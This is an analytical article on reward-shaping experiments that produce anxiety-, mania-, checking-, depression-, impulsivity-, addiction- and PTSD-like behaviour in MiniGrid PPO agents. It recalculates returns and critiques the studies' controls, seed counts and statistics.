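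The laps may have been useful, though, because the actor has no memory and cannot see the whole room. If the grid's outermost cells are walls, as is usual in MiniGrid, the open floor is 8 × 8 cells. An agent walking along one edge sees four rows of it, so a full lap brings every cell into view. The wall also protects one side of the agent from obstacles. Following it is therefore a sensible way to search for a goal, and nothing in RSv7-A's reward concerns repetition or checking.

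RSv7-B also moved away from the centre, but it went into corners, even when no obstacle was near, and often stayed there. When an obstacle approached, it turned on the spot until the obstacle was out of view. Prasad and colleagues likened this behaviour to excessive attention to threats and a reluctance to leave safe places.

### The labels against the measurements

Prasad and colleagues measured win rate, stress, aversions and distraction. The *win rate* is the share of games in which the agent reaches the goal. *Stress* is a weighted sum of how far each appraisal falls short of 1. An *aversion* occurs when the agent turns completely around and then moves forward. A *distraction* occurs when the agent loses sight of the goal after first seeing it.

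| Measure | Room | Baseline | RSv5 | RSv7-A | RSv7-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | GW-A | 79% | 89% | 48% | 37% |
| | GW-B | 50% | 16% | 46% | 17% |
| Stress | GW-A | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| | GW-B | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Aversions | GW-A | 145 | 136 | 94 | 79 |
| | GW-B | 124 | 121 | 93 | 48 |
| Distractions | GW-A | 220 | 212 | 364 | 397 |
| | GW-B | 414 | 242 | 424 | 224 |

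Stress levels differed little between the agents. In GW-A, the labelled agents' stress was 0.05 and 0.06 above the baseline, and in GW-B, RSv7-A's was slightly below it. The unshaped appraisal agent in GW-B had the highest stress in either room, 0.61, and also the highest win rate in GW-B.

This number is a poor measure of fear because the formula also counts distance from the goal as stress. Coping potential has a weight of 0.35, and the two goal appraisals together have 0.45. For an agent in the corner farthest from the goal, with no obstacle in view, distance from the goal adds 0.38 to its stress. An agent one step from the goal with all five obstacles in view also gets 0.38 from these three appraisals, nearly all of it from the obstacles. An agent that hides from threats by staying away from the goal therefore lowers one part of its score but raises another.

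Both labelled agents have fewer aversions than the baseline in both rooms, the opposite of what an anxiety label would suggest. The definition of an aversion may partly explain this, because an agent that turns on the spot in a corner and never moves away has none. The measure therefore misses the behaviour that led to RSv7-B's label.

The counts are also totals, and the agents did not all play the same number of games. The baseline played 33. RSv7-A must have played at least 21 to have a win rate of 0.4761 (10 wins), and RSv7-B at least 19 to have a win rate of 0.3684 (7 wins). If they played exactly 21 and 19 games, the three agents had nearly the same number of aversions per game, with 4.4 for the baseline, 4.5 for RSv7-A and 4.2 for RSv7-B.

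Distractions, where an agent loses sight of the goal, are better evidence. In GW-A both labelled agents had far more of them than the baseline, as expected of agents that turn away from the goal or spin. In GW-B, however, RSv7-A was level with the baseline and RSv7-B had about half as many. The successful appraisal agent again had the highest count, 555. An agent has to see the goal before it can lose sight of it, so a low count can mean that the agent pursued the goal steadily or never found it.

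The shares of left and right turns match the agent's description most closely for RSv7-B. In GW-A, it turned left about seven times as often as right, compared with 1.3 times for the baseline, which is consistent with spinning in one direction. In GW-B, it turned left more than fifty times as often as right, although its three action shares add up to only 94%, so at least one must be wrong. RSv7-A's left-to-right ratio in GW-A was only 1.5, lower than RSv5's 2.3, so its anticlockwise laps hardly show in the totals.

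### RSv5 and RSv7-B

RSv5, which has no clinical label, was among the best agents in GW-A, winning 89% of games, but it won only 16% in GW-B, slightly less than RSv7-B. RSv7-B's reward penalised closeness to the goal, but RSv5's encouraged the agent to approach it, so that penalty cannot explain RSv5's poor result. The drop looks like a generalisation failure. RSv4, whose reward also encouraged approaching the goal, fell from 92% in GW-A to 35% in GW-B.

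RSv7-B had a win rate of only 37% even in GW-A, where most agents did well, so a failure to generalise does not explain its poor results there. But the win rate in GW-B is not enough to distinguish a generalisation failure from the supposed trait. Judged only by their win rates in GW-B, RSv5 and RSv7-B are equally bad at reaching the goal, and RSv7-A is nearly as good as the baseline.

Even in GW-A, a low win rate shows only that something is wrong. Comparing returns can help show whether RSv7-B's reward favoured staying in the corner.

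### Did hiding earn more than reaching the goal?

Prasad and colleagues give no discount factor, so this comparison uses 0.99, the value in the 2026 follow-up. It also assumes a limit of 400 steps, with the agent in one corner of the 8 × 8 floor and a stationary goal in the opposite corner, 14 moves and one turn away. Two of the five obstacles are assumed to be in view on average while the agent crosses and none while it hides, and nothing is assumed to be able to hit it in the corner. Goal congruence would be negative at this distance, so it is counted as 0.

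Motivational relevance in the corner is 0.278, which costs the agent 0.0278 at each step. Hiding until time runs out is therefore worth

$$-0.0278\,(1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots + 0.99^{399}) \approx -2.73$$

An agent that crosses receives a larger penalty at each step, rising from 0.07 at the start to 0.23 just before the goal. After discounting, these penalties total 1.76 and the goal reward is 0.84, so the return is −0.92. Hiding gives a much lower return. Even an agent that was certain to hit an obstacle halfway would do better than one that hides, with a return of about −1.6, because the collision would end the penalties.

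On these assumptions, staying in the corner was a learning failure. The penalty for closeness probably contributed by discouraging exploration, much as the small penalty for wrong steps did in Malegaonkar's experiment.

The turning, by contrast, fits an induced trait. If the agent stays in its corner, its return is −6.66 with two obstacles in view and −2.73 if it turns them out of view. The reward therefore favours turning away, and a tenfold larger $\epsilon$ makes the gain ten times as large.

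The conclusion about staying put, however, depends on the discount factor and on how the reward treats goal congruence. Below a discount factor of about 0.97, hiding earns more than crossing because the agent gives less weight to the hundreds of later penalties. If the reward used negative values of goal congruence, the penalty in the farthest corner would become a tiny bonus, making hiding worth +0.22 and crossing −0.85. With the goal one cell closer, hiding would fall to −1.2 and crossing would again be better, at about −0.8. A moving goal would seldom stay in the one place that makes hiding the better choice.

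### Did RSv6 make an early collision pay?

RSv6 penalises the agent for being near the goal and for not seeing obstacles, so the agent is penalised on nearly every step. A collision carries a penalty of 1 but ends the episode, which prevents further penalties. *Termination bias* is an agent's tendency to end an episode early to avoid further penalties. *DERAIL* (2020) includes a minimal test for it with three states. The agent can alternate between two of them until time runs out or move to the third, which ends the episode. If every reward is −1, the best policy is to end the episode at once.

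Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, studied the same problem in MiniGrid, using PPO to train agents to imitate an expert. In one condition, every step had a negative reward. This helped in rooms where the episode ended only when the agent reached the goal, because the agent hurried to it. In rooms where lava or the wrong door could also end the episode, the agents learned poor policies.

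With the same room and assumptions as before, the returns for RSv7-B and RSv6 are:

| What the agent does | RSv7-B | RSv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses to the goal in 15 steps | −0.92 | −1.20 |
| Collides on the fifth step | −1.35 | −1.44 |
| Stays in the corner with no obstacle in view | −2.73 | −12.55 |

For RSv6, a collision on the fifth step is better than any way of waiting in the corner. Waiting is worth −2.73 even when all five obstacles are in view, which removes the penalty on coping potential. Reaching the goal is slightly better than that collision if the agent can cross safely. But a collision on the second step would be worth −1.17, and a one-in-five chance of colliding halfway lowers the value of crossing to about −1.3. Heading for the goal is therefore better when it is nearby, but an early collision is better when an obstacle is close and the goal is far away, especially for an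 agent that is still bad at dodging.

The test results are consistent with an agent that rushes into obstacles. RSv6 won 11% of its games in GW-A and 10% in GW-B. Over 70% of its actions were forward moves, the highest share of any agent. Its exact win rate in GW-A, 0.1130, requires at least 115 games, compared with 33 for the baseline. If the researchers tested each agent for a similar number of steps, RSv6's games were very short. The tables do not separate collisions from timeouts, so it is an inference that RSv6 lost by hitting obstacles.

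RSv6 also has the highest "average return" in both rooms, 0.89 and 0.98. These averages must include only the games it won, since an agent that lost nine games in ten could not otherwise average close to 1. A return of 0.98 means it reached the goal in about 2% of the time limit, or about eight steps if the limit was 400. RSv6 probably won only when the goal happened to be close.

### Eleven agents, one run each

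Prasad later acknowledged that the 2024 study had labelled the behaviour after the fact and reported single runs. With eleven agents and no symptom chosen in advance, the researchers had many chances to find something that resembled a disorder. They could have chosen a measure beforehand, such as time spent in corners or the number of full laps, and set a threshold for what would qualify.

The small number of games adds further uncertainty. The baseline won 26 of 33 games, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 62% to 89% for its win rate. Prasad and colleagues name RSv1 the best configuration in both rooms, but its 88% win rate in GW-A lies inside that interval, so the study does not establish that it was better than the baseline there.

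The paper's own overall scores do not support that claim for GW-B either, where the unshaped appraisal agent scored 0.75 and RSv1 scored 0.71. The scores also do not match the paper's formula, which adds up the returns from wins, subtracts 1 for each loss and divides by the number of games. With an average return of 0.75 per win, the baseline should score 0.38 in GW-A, but the published score is 0.69.

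RSv7-B's low win rate in GW-A is harder to attribute to a few unlucky games. Even if it played only 19 games, the gap between its 37% and the baseline's 79% is more than three standard errors. But it was trained only once, so its random seed could still be the cause.

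## Seven behaviour patterns, each produced by one change to the reward or the discount (2026)

In July 2026 Prasad, now writing alone, published a preprint that tries to fix these weaknesses. The new experiments change one thing at a time, measure a behaviour chosen in advance, and repeat each condition at four doses with at least ten seeds. Prasad aims to build a testbed for computational psychiatry, which models mental disorders as faults in learning and decision-making.

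The preprint carries a copyright line for AAAI 2027, a large AI conference, but this does not mean that the conference has accepted it. AAAI will not announce its final decisions until 30 November 2026. Prasad carried out all 1,375 grid-world runs. One script produces every table from the saved results, which guards against copying errors, but a replication would need somebody else to train the agents.

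### One added term at a time

Each agent trains with PPO and the six appraisals that Prasad and colleagues used in 2024. If the environment's reward is $r$, the agent receives

$$\tilde r = r + \epsilon f$$

where $\epsilon$ is the dose and $f$ is a single term that differs between conditions. The exception is impulsivity, where $f$ is zero and the dose lowers the discount factor from its usual 0.99 to $1-\epsilon$.

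| Prasad's label | Added term $f$ | Doses |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | minus the share of threats in view | 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 |
| Mania | minus the share of threats out of view | 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 |
| Obsessive-compulsive checking | 1 for a return to a checkpoint, then ½, ¼ and so on | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 |
| Depression | −1 for each move forward | 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 |
| Impulsivity | none (lower discount factor) | 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 |
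| Addiction | 1 for each step on a drug tile | 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 |
| Post-traumatic stress (PTSD) | −1 on a shock tile | 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 |

None of these terms is potential-based. One can calculate whether a given dose changes the best policy. After training, each agent played 40 test episodes, still sampling its actions from its policy.

### Two goals, one behind lava

The anxiety condition has the same form as RSv2 from 2024. Prasad built a 9 × 9 room for it, called Approach-Avoidance, with two goals at equal distance. The path to the more valuable goal runs through a corridor lined with lava. The path to the other goal is open, but that goal is worth only 0.15 times as much. The main measure is the share of episodes in which the agent chooses the risky goal.

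Untreated agents chose it 73% of the time. At the four doses the share fell to 43%, 20%, 10% and 0%.

The confidence intervals on these figures suggest that a higher dose made more agents avoid the corridor altogether, rather than making each agent avoid it more often. Prasad used 30 seeds here, so the figures for the first three doses correspond to 13, 6 and 3 agents out of 30. If each agent went to the same goal every time, the usual formula would give intervals of ±0.18, ±0.15 and ±0.11, which are exactly the published ones.

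It also means that about 8 of the 30 untreated agents settled on the poor goal without any penalty. In another ten untreated runs, which Prasad trained for a different experiment, only five chose the risky goal.

To see when avoidance pays, assume that the goals are worth 1 and 0.15 and are ten steps away. The risky goal is then worth $0.85 \times 0.99^9 \approx 0.78$ more than the safe one. The penalty costs the most if every threat is in view throughout the risky route and none on the safe route, in which case it adds up to

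$$\epsilon\,(1 + 0.99 + \dots + 0.99^9) \approx 9.56\,\epsilon$$

| Dose | Largest possible cost of the penalty | Extra value of the risky goal | Agents choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.78 | 22 of 30 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 13 of 30 |
| 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.78 | 6 of 30 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 3 of 30 |
| 0.3 | 2.87 | 0.78 | 0 of 30 |

At doses of 0.01 and 0.03, the risky goal gives more reward even in this worst case, and it still does if the goals are twenty steps away. The danger of the lava doesn't change the result much either, because at 0.03 an agent would have to fall in on roughly half its attempts for the safe goal to be better. Most of the agents at these doses therefore missed a better policy. The penalty evidently contributed, perhaps because agents often fall into the lava early in training and the penalty makes the corridor look even worse.

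At a dose of 0.1, the safe goal yields more reward only if the average share of threats in view is at least 81 percentage points higher on the risky route. That is unlikely, because an agent can't see behind itself, so the lava drops out of view as the agent advances. At 0.3, the required difference is only 27 points, and avoidance is probably the best policy. The condition is therefore mostly a learning failure at the low doses and an induced trait at the highest, although it looks like one trait growing stronger.

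### A shock on the short route

The PTSD condition also lets the agent choose between a short route to the goal, where one tile gives it a shock, and a long detour that avoids the tile. Prasad measured the agent's average distance from the tile, which rose from 2.20 cells without a shock to 2.99, 3.22, 3.88 and 5.76.

At the top dose, the interval is ±0.00, so all the agents kept the same distance. At the lower doses, it is about ±1 cell. The averages and intervals are close to those expected if two, three and five of ten agents took the full detour and the others walked straight over the tile.

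Whether the detour gives a higher return depends on its length. If the short route takes 8 steps, the detour 18, and an episode at most 300, the detour lowers the return by about 0.11, through discounting and MiniGrid's deduction for time. Shocks of 0.2 and 0.4 would then justify the detour and a shock of 0.05 would not, while at 0.1 the two routes would be nearly equal. Under these assumptions, about half the agents at 0.2 walked into a shock they should have avoided. An agent that detours at 0.4 is choosing the route with the higher return, so the detour alone is weak evidence of anything like trauma.

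### The same changes in four rooms

Prasad tried the mania, checking and depression conditions in Approach-Avoidance and in three standard MiniGrid rooms. Dynamic-Obstacles has moving obstacles, LavaGap has a strip of lava with one opening, and LavaCrossing is a larger room that the agent must also cross without touching lava.

| Main assay | Room | Untreated | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 |
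|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mania: death rate | Dynamic-Obstacles | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | LavaGap | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| | LavaCrossing | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| | Approach-Avoidance | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Checking rate | Dynamic-Obstacles | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| | LavaGap | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| | LavaCrossing | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
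| | Approach-Avoidance | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Depression: share of forward moves | Dynamic-Obstacles | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | LavaGap | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | LavaCrossing | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Approach-Avoidance | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The effort penalty in the depression condition has a nearly all-or-nothing effect. In two of the rooms, a penalty of 0.01 per forward move was enough to stop the agents moving, although ten moves would subtract only about a tenth of the goal's reward. The penalty had to reach 0.02 in LavaGap and 0.05 in Approach-Avoidance to stop them.

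The mania condition reverses the threat penalty, so an agent loses reward when threats are out of view. Prasad describes the agent's deaths in this condition as a reckless approach to danger. But dying also ends the penalties, so termination bias may explain the deaths instead. It may also explain RSv6's losses in 2024.

This explanation works well when the obstacles move. A collision carries a penalty of 1. At a dose of 0.1, twenty steps with no obstacle in view carry a total penalty of 1.8, and an agent cannot keep five moving obstacles in view for long. Colliding early therefore brings a smaller penalty than wandering about, and every episode at this dose ended in death.

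According to the Farama Foundation's *Lava Gap*, touching lava in the standard room ends the episode with a reward of zero, so an agent that dies loses only the reward for reaching the goal. Suppose the goal is ten steps away and therefore worth 0.91. At a dose of 0.1, the penalties on the way add up to at most 0.96, while an agent that dies on the third step could receive up to 0.30 in penalties. Reaching the goal is better even if lava is never in view, so the 26% of episodes that ended in death at this dose were mistakes under the training reward.

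At a penalty of 0.3, about three steps with all the lava out of view cancel the value of the goal. An agent that has passed through the gap has the lava behind it and receives the full penalty until it reaches the goal, so crossing can be worth less than dying. The agent can also stop where all the lava is in view and receive no penalty. Dying would not increase its reward there, although an agent that still acts partly at random may eventually step into the lava.

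The length of the fatal episodes would help distinguish these explanations. Agents that die to avoid losing more reward should do so within a few steps, while accidents should happen after a long stay near the lava. Changing the reward for dying is another test. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) found the same problem in a simulated pendulum, where stopping the simulation early avoided further negative reward, and suggested a penalty for termination or a bonus for each step survived. If the deaths disappeared once dying carried a large penalty, attraction to danger would be a poor description of the original behaviour.

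In Approach-Avoidance no agent died at any dose. Either goal also ends the episode there, and pays for it, which may be why.

### Three designs for compulsive checking

Prasad discarded two designs for the checking condition before finding one that worked. The first penalised low certainty because Prasad expected uncertain agents to check things again. Instead, agents given the strongest penalty checked less than untreated agents.

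The failure came from how certainty was defined. The penalty applied to an evenly spread policy, so an agent could avoid it by making a near-certain choice at every step, without going back to check anything. This kind of certainty also has little to do with the doubt that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder describe, such as whether they really turned off the stove.

Prasad then gave the agents a constant bonus for each return to a checkpoint. When the bonus was below a certain size, the agents ignored it and solved the task normally. Above that size, they returned again and again and never finished the task. Prasad saw no intermediate amount of checking.

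A short calculation shows why a constant bonus should behave like this. Let the goal be worth 0.9 from the checkpoint, and suppose that leaving the checkpoint and coming back takes four steps, with the bonus $b$ on the fourth. One more round is worthwhile if

$$0.99^3\, b + 0.99^4 \times 0.9 > 0.9, \quad\text{that is,}\quad b > 0.037$$

After the round, the agent is back where it was, with the same choice and the same numbers. If one round is worthwhile, so is the next, and the best policy is to continue for as long as the episode allows. If one round is not worthwhile, no round is. (Near the time limit the numbers change slightly, but the agent does not see a clock.)

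Prasad's final design halves the bonus at each return. The total for an episode is then

$$\epsilon\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{2^{n-1}}\right) = 2\epsilon\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2^n}\right)$$

after $n$ returns. This stays below $2\epsilon$ however often the agent comes back, so even the highest dose of 0.6 can never pay more than 1.2.

Checking rises gradually with the dose because each return earns less than the last, while the loss from delaying the goal stays the same. The bound alone would not have this effect. With the numbers above, two returns are worthwhile at a dose of 0.1, since the third would earn only 0.025. Three are worthwhile at 0.2, four at 0.4 and five at 0.6. Doubling the dose adds one worthwhile return, which fits the way the measured rates rise and then level off.

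A well-trained agent should therefore check a few times and go on to the goal. The checking is an induced trait because the reward function rewards it. It works in the wrong direction as a model of compulsion, because each visit gives Prasad's agent less reason to check again, while checking in people seems to lead to more checking. *The Paradoxical Effect of Repeated Body Checking on Subjective Uncertainty* describes an experiment in which participants who repeatedly checked their own bodies became less certain of their memory of the last body part checked, although the memory was as accurate as before. Participants who repeatedly checked a neutral object kept their certainty. Earlier studies had found the same loss of certainty with stoves, light bulbs and locks, and researchers think this growing doubt prompts people to check again.

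### A smaller discount factor

For impulsivity, Prasad used a corridor with a reward of 0.5 about three steps away and a reward of 1.0 about nine steps away. The condition leaves the rewards alone and changes only how much the agent values later ones. The two choices are worth the same when

$$0.5\,\gamma^2 = \gamma^8, \quad\text{so}\quad \gamma^6 = 0.5 \quad\text{and}\quad \gamma \approx 0.89$$

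Only the six steps between the rewards affect this result. An extra turn at the start would delay both rewards equally, so it would not change the crossover.

| Discount factor | Value of the near reward | Value of the far reward | Near reward chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (untreated) | 0.49 | 0.92 | 46% |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 61% |
| 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 56% |
| 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 100% |
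| 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 94% |

Choices change sharply between 0.90 and 0.80, which lie on either side of the predicted value, and Prasad presents this as the kind of crossover that defines impulsive choice. The agents behaved almost exactly as they should below the crossover.

A well-trained agent with a discount factor of 0.99 should ignore the near reward, because taking it gives up nearly half the available value. The untreated agents took it in 46% of episodes. At 0.90 the two rewards are worth nearly the same, so an even split loses little value, but that does not justify an even split at 0.95 or 0.99.

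These agents also seem to have failed in a different way from those in the lava corridor. If each agent had always made the same choice, the interval around 61% would be about ±32 percentage points with ten seeds. The published interval is ±16, so at least some agents must have chosen the near reward in some episodes and the far one in others. The experiment shows that a low discount factor leads agents to the near reward, but not that they preferred the far one beforehand. Comparing them with a competent untreated agent would need training that first brought the 46% close to zero.

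### A tile that pays on every step

For the addiction condition, Prasad put a drug tile in one corner of a 9 × 9 room and the goal in the opposite corner. The agent receives the bonus on every step it spends on the tile, so it can stand still or turn on the spot there and keep collecting the bonus until time runs out.

If the tile and the goal are each ten steps from the start and an episode lasts at most 300 steps, reaching the goal gives a return of 0.89, and staying on the tile from the tenth step to the end gives a return of about 86 times the dose.

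| Dose | Return from staying on the tile | Return from the goal | Time spent on the tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 2% |
| 0.02 | 1.73 | 0.89 | 0% |
| 0.05 | 4.32 | 0.89 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 8.64 | 0.89 | 76% |

At 0.05 and 0.1, the agents that stayed on the tile had found a much better policy. Oddly, the agents at 0.02 ignored the tile, even though it gives almost twice as much reward as the goal. Their behaviour looks normal, but they failed to learn the better policy. This holds for any time limit above about 70 steps.

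Prasad places a "vulnerability threshold" near 0.05 and compares it to thresholds in models of addiction. The reward alone implies a threshold close to 0.01. Exploration probably explains the gap, since an agent that has learned to reach the goal soon ends its episodes there and seldom stays on the tile long enough to discover how much reward it gives. Longer training or a larger entropy bonus should lower the apparent threshold. The wide interval at 0.05, ±27 percentage points, also suggests that some agents had discovered the tile and others had not.

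Prasad cites Redish's model as support for the drug bonus, but the tile, like the drug in Snake, gives only an ordinary reward. Prasad's agents give up a smaller reward for a larger one. This is closer to the economic theory of rational addiction, in which the user maximises value over time. Redish argues against that theory in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*.

The two accounts predict different responses to cost. In Redish's simulations, raising the cost reduced drug choices only about half as steeply as choices of natural rewards (slopes of −0.8 and −1.5), and the model predicts that drug choices become less sensitive to cost with experience. One could test Prasad's agents by subtracting reward for each step on the tile, or by raising the value of the goal above 8.64 at the highest dose. An agent that has correctly learned the value of an ordinary bonus should leave the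 tile once the goal is worth more, however long it has been there, if it explores enough to detect the change.

### Does behaviour rise steadily with the dose?

The published averages do not quite support Prasad's report that every condition shows a graded, monotone response, in which a larger dose never reduces the effect. The share of near rewards falls from 61% to 56% between the first two impulsivity doses, and from 100% to 94% between the last two. Time on the drug tile falls from 2% to 0%. All three reversals are small compared with the confidence intervals, so they are not evidence that a larger dose weakens the effect.

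The claim also fails for mania in Approach-Avoidance, where the death rate is zero for the untreated agents and at every dose. Prasad counts this room among the four in which the condition produced a monotone response. A constant rate is monotone in the mathematical sense, but the change to the reward had no measured effect on deaths there.

"Graded" also overstates the results for several of the other patterns. Forward movement collapses between one dose and the next, and the death rate among moving obstacles rises from 1% to 100% between adjacent doses. Checking shows the clearest gradual response, but Prasad chose its doses by sweeping candidate settings and keeping the range in which checking rose while the agents still solved the task. This is a reasonable way to build a controllable agent, but it means the doses were selected partly because they produced a rising curve. Running new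 seeds at doses between the chosen ones would test that curve more fairly.

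## Which controls, test environments and measures separated the patterns from poor performance

Poor learning could also produce behaviour that changes with the dose, so Prasad compared the treated agents with four controls that received none of the seven changes. Three of the controls come from the 2024 study by Prasad and colleagues: a plain PPO agent, an agent whose critic received random numbers, and an agent with the appraisals but no reward shaping.

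The new control shows whether an unrelated added reward would produce the same patterns. It adds a curiosity bonus called random network distillation (RND). A network with fixed random weights turns each view into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict that list. The second network's predictions are poor for views the agent has rarely seen, and the agent's bonus grows with the prediction error.

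| Room | Measure | Plain PPO | Random numbers | RND | Appraisals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic-Obstacles | Success | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| | Distance from threats | 2.19 | 2.23 | 2.08 | 2.28 |
| LavaGap | Success | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| | Distance from threats | 2.08 | 2.09 | 1.78 | 2.02 |
| LavaCrossing | Success | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| | Distance from threats | 2.57 | 2.52 | 2.30 | 2.46 |
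| Approach-Avoidance | Success | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Distance from threats | 4.37 | 4.81 | 3.50 | 4.99 |

The RND agent is a counterexample to Prasad's conclusion that no control reproduces any of the patterns. The pattern in question is mania, whose main measure is the death rate. The RND agent almost never reached the goal in the two lava rooms, which Prasad attributes to its wandering into the lava while exploring. If so, it died about as often as the agents at the highest mania dose, and it stayed closer to the lava than the other controls. A high death rate therefore cannot distinguish attraction to danger from too much exploration.

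Prasad's report that success stayed high in the other controls is wrong for the room with moving obstacles, where the appraisal agent succeeded in only 10% of episodes. Any comparison in that room therefore starts from an agent that already fails most of the time.

### What the smallest anxiety dose did

The treated agents' critics received the appraisals, so the appraisal agent is the control that differs from those agents only in its reward. The choice of control matters in Approach-Avoidance, where plain PPO took the risky route 73% of the time and the appraisal agent took it 53%.

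At the smallest anxiety dose, the rate of risky choices was 43% ± 18, while it was 73% for plain PPO and 53% for the appraisal agent. If each group had 30 seeds, the dose lowered the rate by 30 ± 24 percentage points compared with plain PPO and by 10 ± 25 compared with the appraisal agent, so the penalty may have had no effect at this dose. The two controls differed by 20 ± 24 points, which could also be chance. From the next dose on, the effect is clear against either control. Treated agents with a rate of 20% were 33 ± 23 points below the appraisal agent.

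### How many seeds are enough?

The number of seeds a study needs depends on the size of the effect and how much results vary between seeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning for language models, calculates that if the standard deviation between seeds is 0.05, 16 seeds per condition are enough to establish a gain of 5 percentage points, while a gain of 2 points takes about 99.

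Prasad's agents vary much more because most of them settle on one route or the other. When agents split about evenly between two fixed choices, the standard deviation is close to 0.5. By the same formula, detecting a drop from 53% to 43% then takes nearly 400 seeds per condition, while detecting a drop from 53% to 20% takes about 30. The 40 test episodes per agent don't help much, since they measure each agent more precisely without adding more agents.

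Recommendations for the minimum number of seeds vary widely. In *CRAX* (2026), a set of tests for safe reinforcement learning, 95% confidence intervals shrank relative to the average score from about 90% at two seeds to 40% at three and 22% at five. They narrowed only slightly after that, so *CRAX* normally uses ten seeds. *Position* (2024), which criticises the use of benchmarks in reinforcement learning, recommends at least 100 seeds for each combination of algorithm and environment. It found that bootstrap intervals, calculated by repeatedly resampling the runs, often missed the true value when there were few seeds. The two results are compatible because a narrow interval can still be wrong. On two tasks in *CRAX*, the interval was even narrower at three seeds than at twenty because the first runs happened to agree.

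Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, show that ten runs can be too few to reveal rare failures. They trained agents with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, on a task where about 5% of runs went very badly. The probability that ten runs include no bad ones is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. In another task, Cliff World, some DQN agents got stuck in a corner in every episode, and a few learned to jump off the cliff immediately. Nobody had added a penalty for threats or a reward for danger. Researchers therefore need to run enough untreated agents to estimate how often such behaviour arises by chance.

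For the same reason, averages that ignore extreme runs are a poor fit for this research. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) favours the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the runs before averaging. About 22 of the 30 plain PPO agents (73%) chose the risky goal. The interquartile mean would drop seven runs from each end and give 94%, leaving out most of the agents that avoided the lava without any penalty.

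Several of Prasad's results have an interval of ±0.00 because every seed behaved alike, but a future agent could still behave differently. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses the Wilson interval, which allows for this. If none of 50 seeds shows a behaviour, the interval for the chance that a new seed will show it runs from 0 to 7.1%. The upper limit rises to 11% for 30 seeds and 28% for ten.

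Prasad's main results compare 64 combinations of condition, room and dose with untreated agents, so about three would look significant at the usual 5% level even if none of the changes had any effect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends correcting for this, and the simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. The smallest anxiety dose would then not differ significantly even from plain PPO (p ≈ 0.02), while a change from 0% to 100% over ten seeds would easily remain significant.

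### The same penalty without the threats

None of the four controls includes a penalty, so they cannot show whether any penalty of the right size would make training worse and send agents to the easy goal. Prasad's strongest control tests this with a penalty that is the same size as the anxiety penalty but unrelated to the agent's situation, so the agent loses reward whether or not it can see a threat.

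Prasad measured the average distance from threats over ten seeds. In Approach-Avoidance, the anxiety pattern appeared only when the penalty depended on the threats in view. This link had a weaker effect in the mania condition, and the effect varied more between seeds. In LavaGap, breaking the link between the penalty and the threats in view made no difference to either condition.

The result in Approach-Avoidance is good evidence against general damage to training. The two goals are equally far away, so an unlinked penalty reduces reward by about the same amount on either route and does not favour the safe one. But the control does not distinguish an induced trait from every kind of learning failure. A linked penalty can also discourage exploration only in the corridor, and at a dose of 0.03 most agents avoided the lava even though the risky goal was worth more.

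*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) uses a tighter version of this design with 16 pairs of copies of a language model. Each update contains eight episodes, two of them with the answer 10. In one copy of each pair, the two episodes with the answer 10 earn a reward of 1. In the other, two episodes drawn without regard to the answers earn it, so both copies receive the same number of rewards in every update. Before training, the researchers checked that the random rewards were independent of the answers.

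Even random rewards can have an effect. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a language model with rewards that contained no information about correctness. According to the paper, such training can strengthen useful behaviour the model already produces, provided the prompt elicits it. When the input was random text with no maths instruction, the model's scores stayed between 14.5% and 23%, but adding the instruction changed the outcome sharply. An experiment that penalises an agent regardless of its behaviour therefore needs an unpenalised agent for comparison, to isolate the penalty's effect.

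### Four measures on a ten-step path

Besides a main measure for each condition, Prasad calculated several others that describe how an agent moves:

- *Wall-hugging* is the share of steps the agent spends next to a wall. Biologists call it thigmotaxis.
- *Freezing* is the share of steps in runs of at least three turns in a row.
- *Repeated action triples* measure how often the agent performs the same three actions in succession again.
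- *Visit entropy* measures how evenly the agent spreads its time over the cells, on a scale from 0 to 1.

For example, an agent might start in a corner of a room of 5 × 5 open cells and follow the wall with the actions forward, forward, left, left, left, left, forward, forward, left, left. These ten actions contain eight overlapping triples, and forward-forward-left, forward-left-left and left-left-left each occur twice. If the measure is the share of triples that have occurred before, the score is 3/8, or 0.375.

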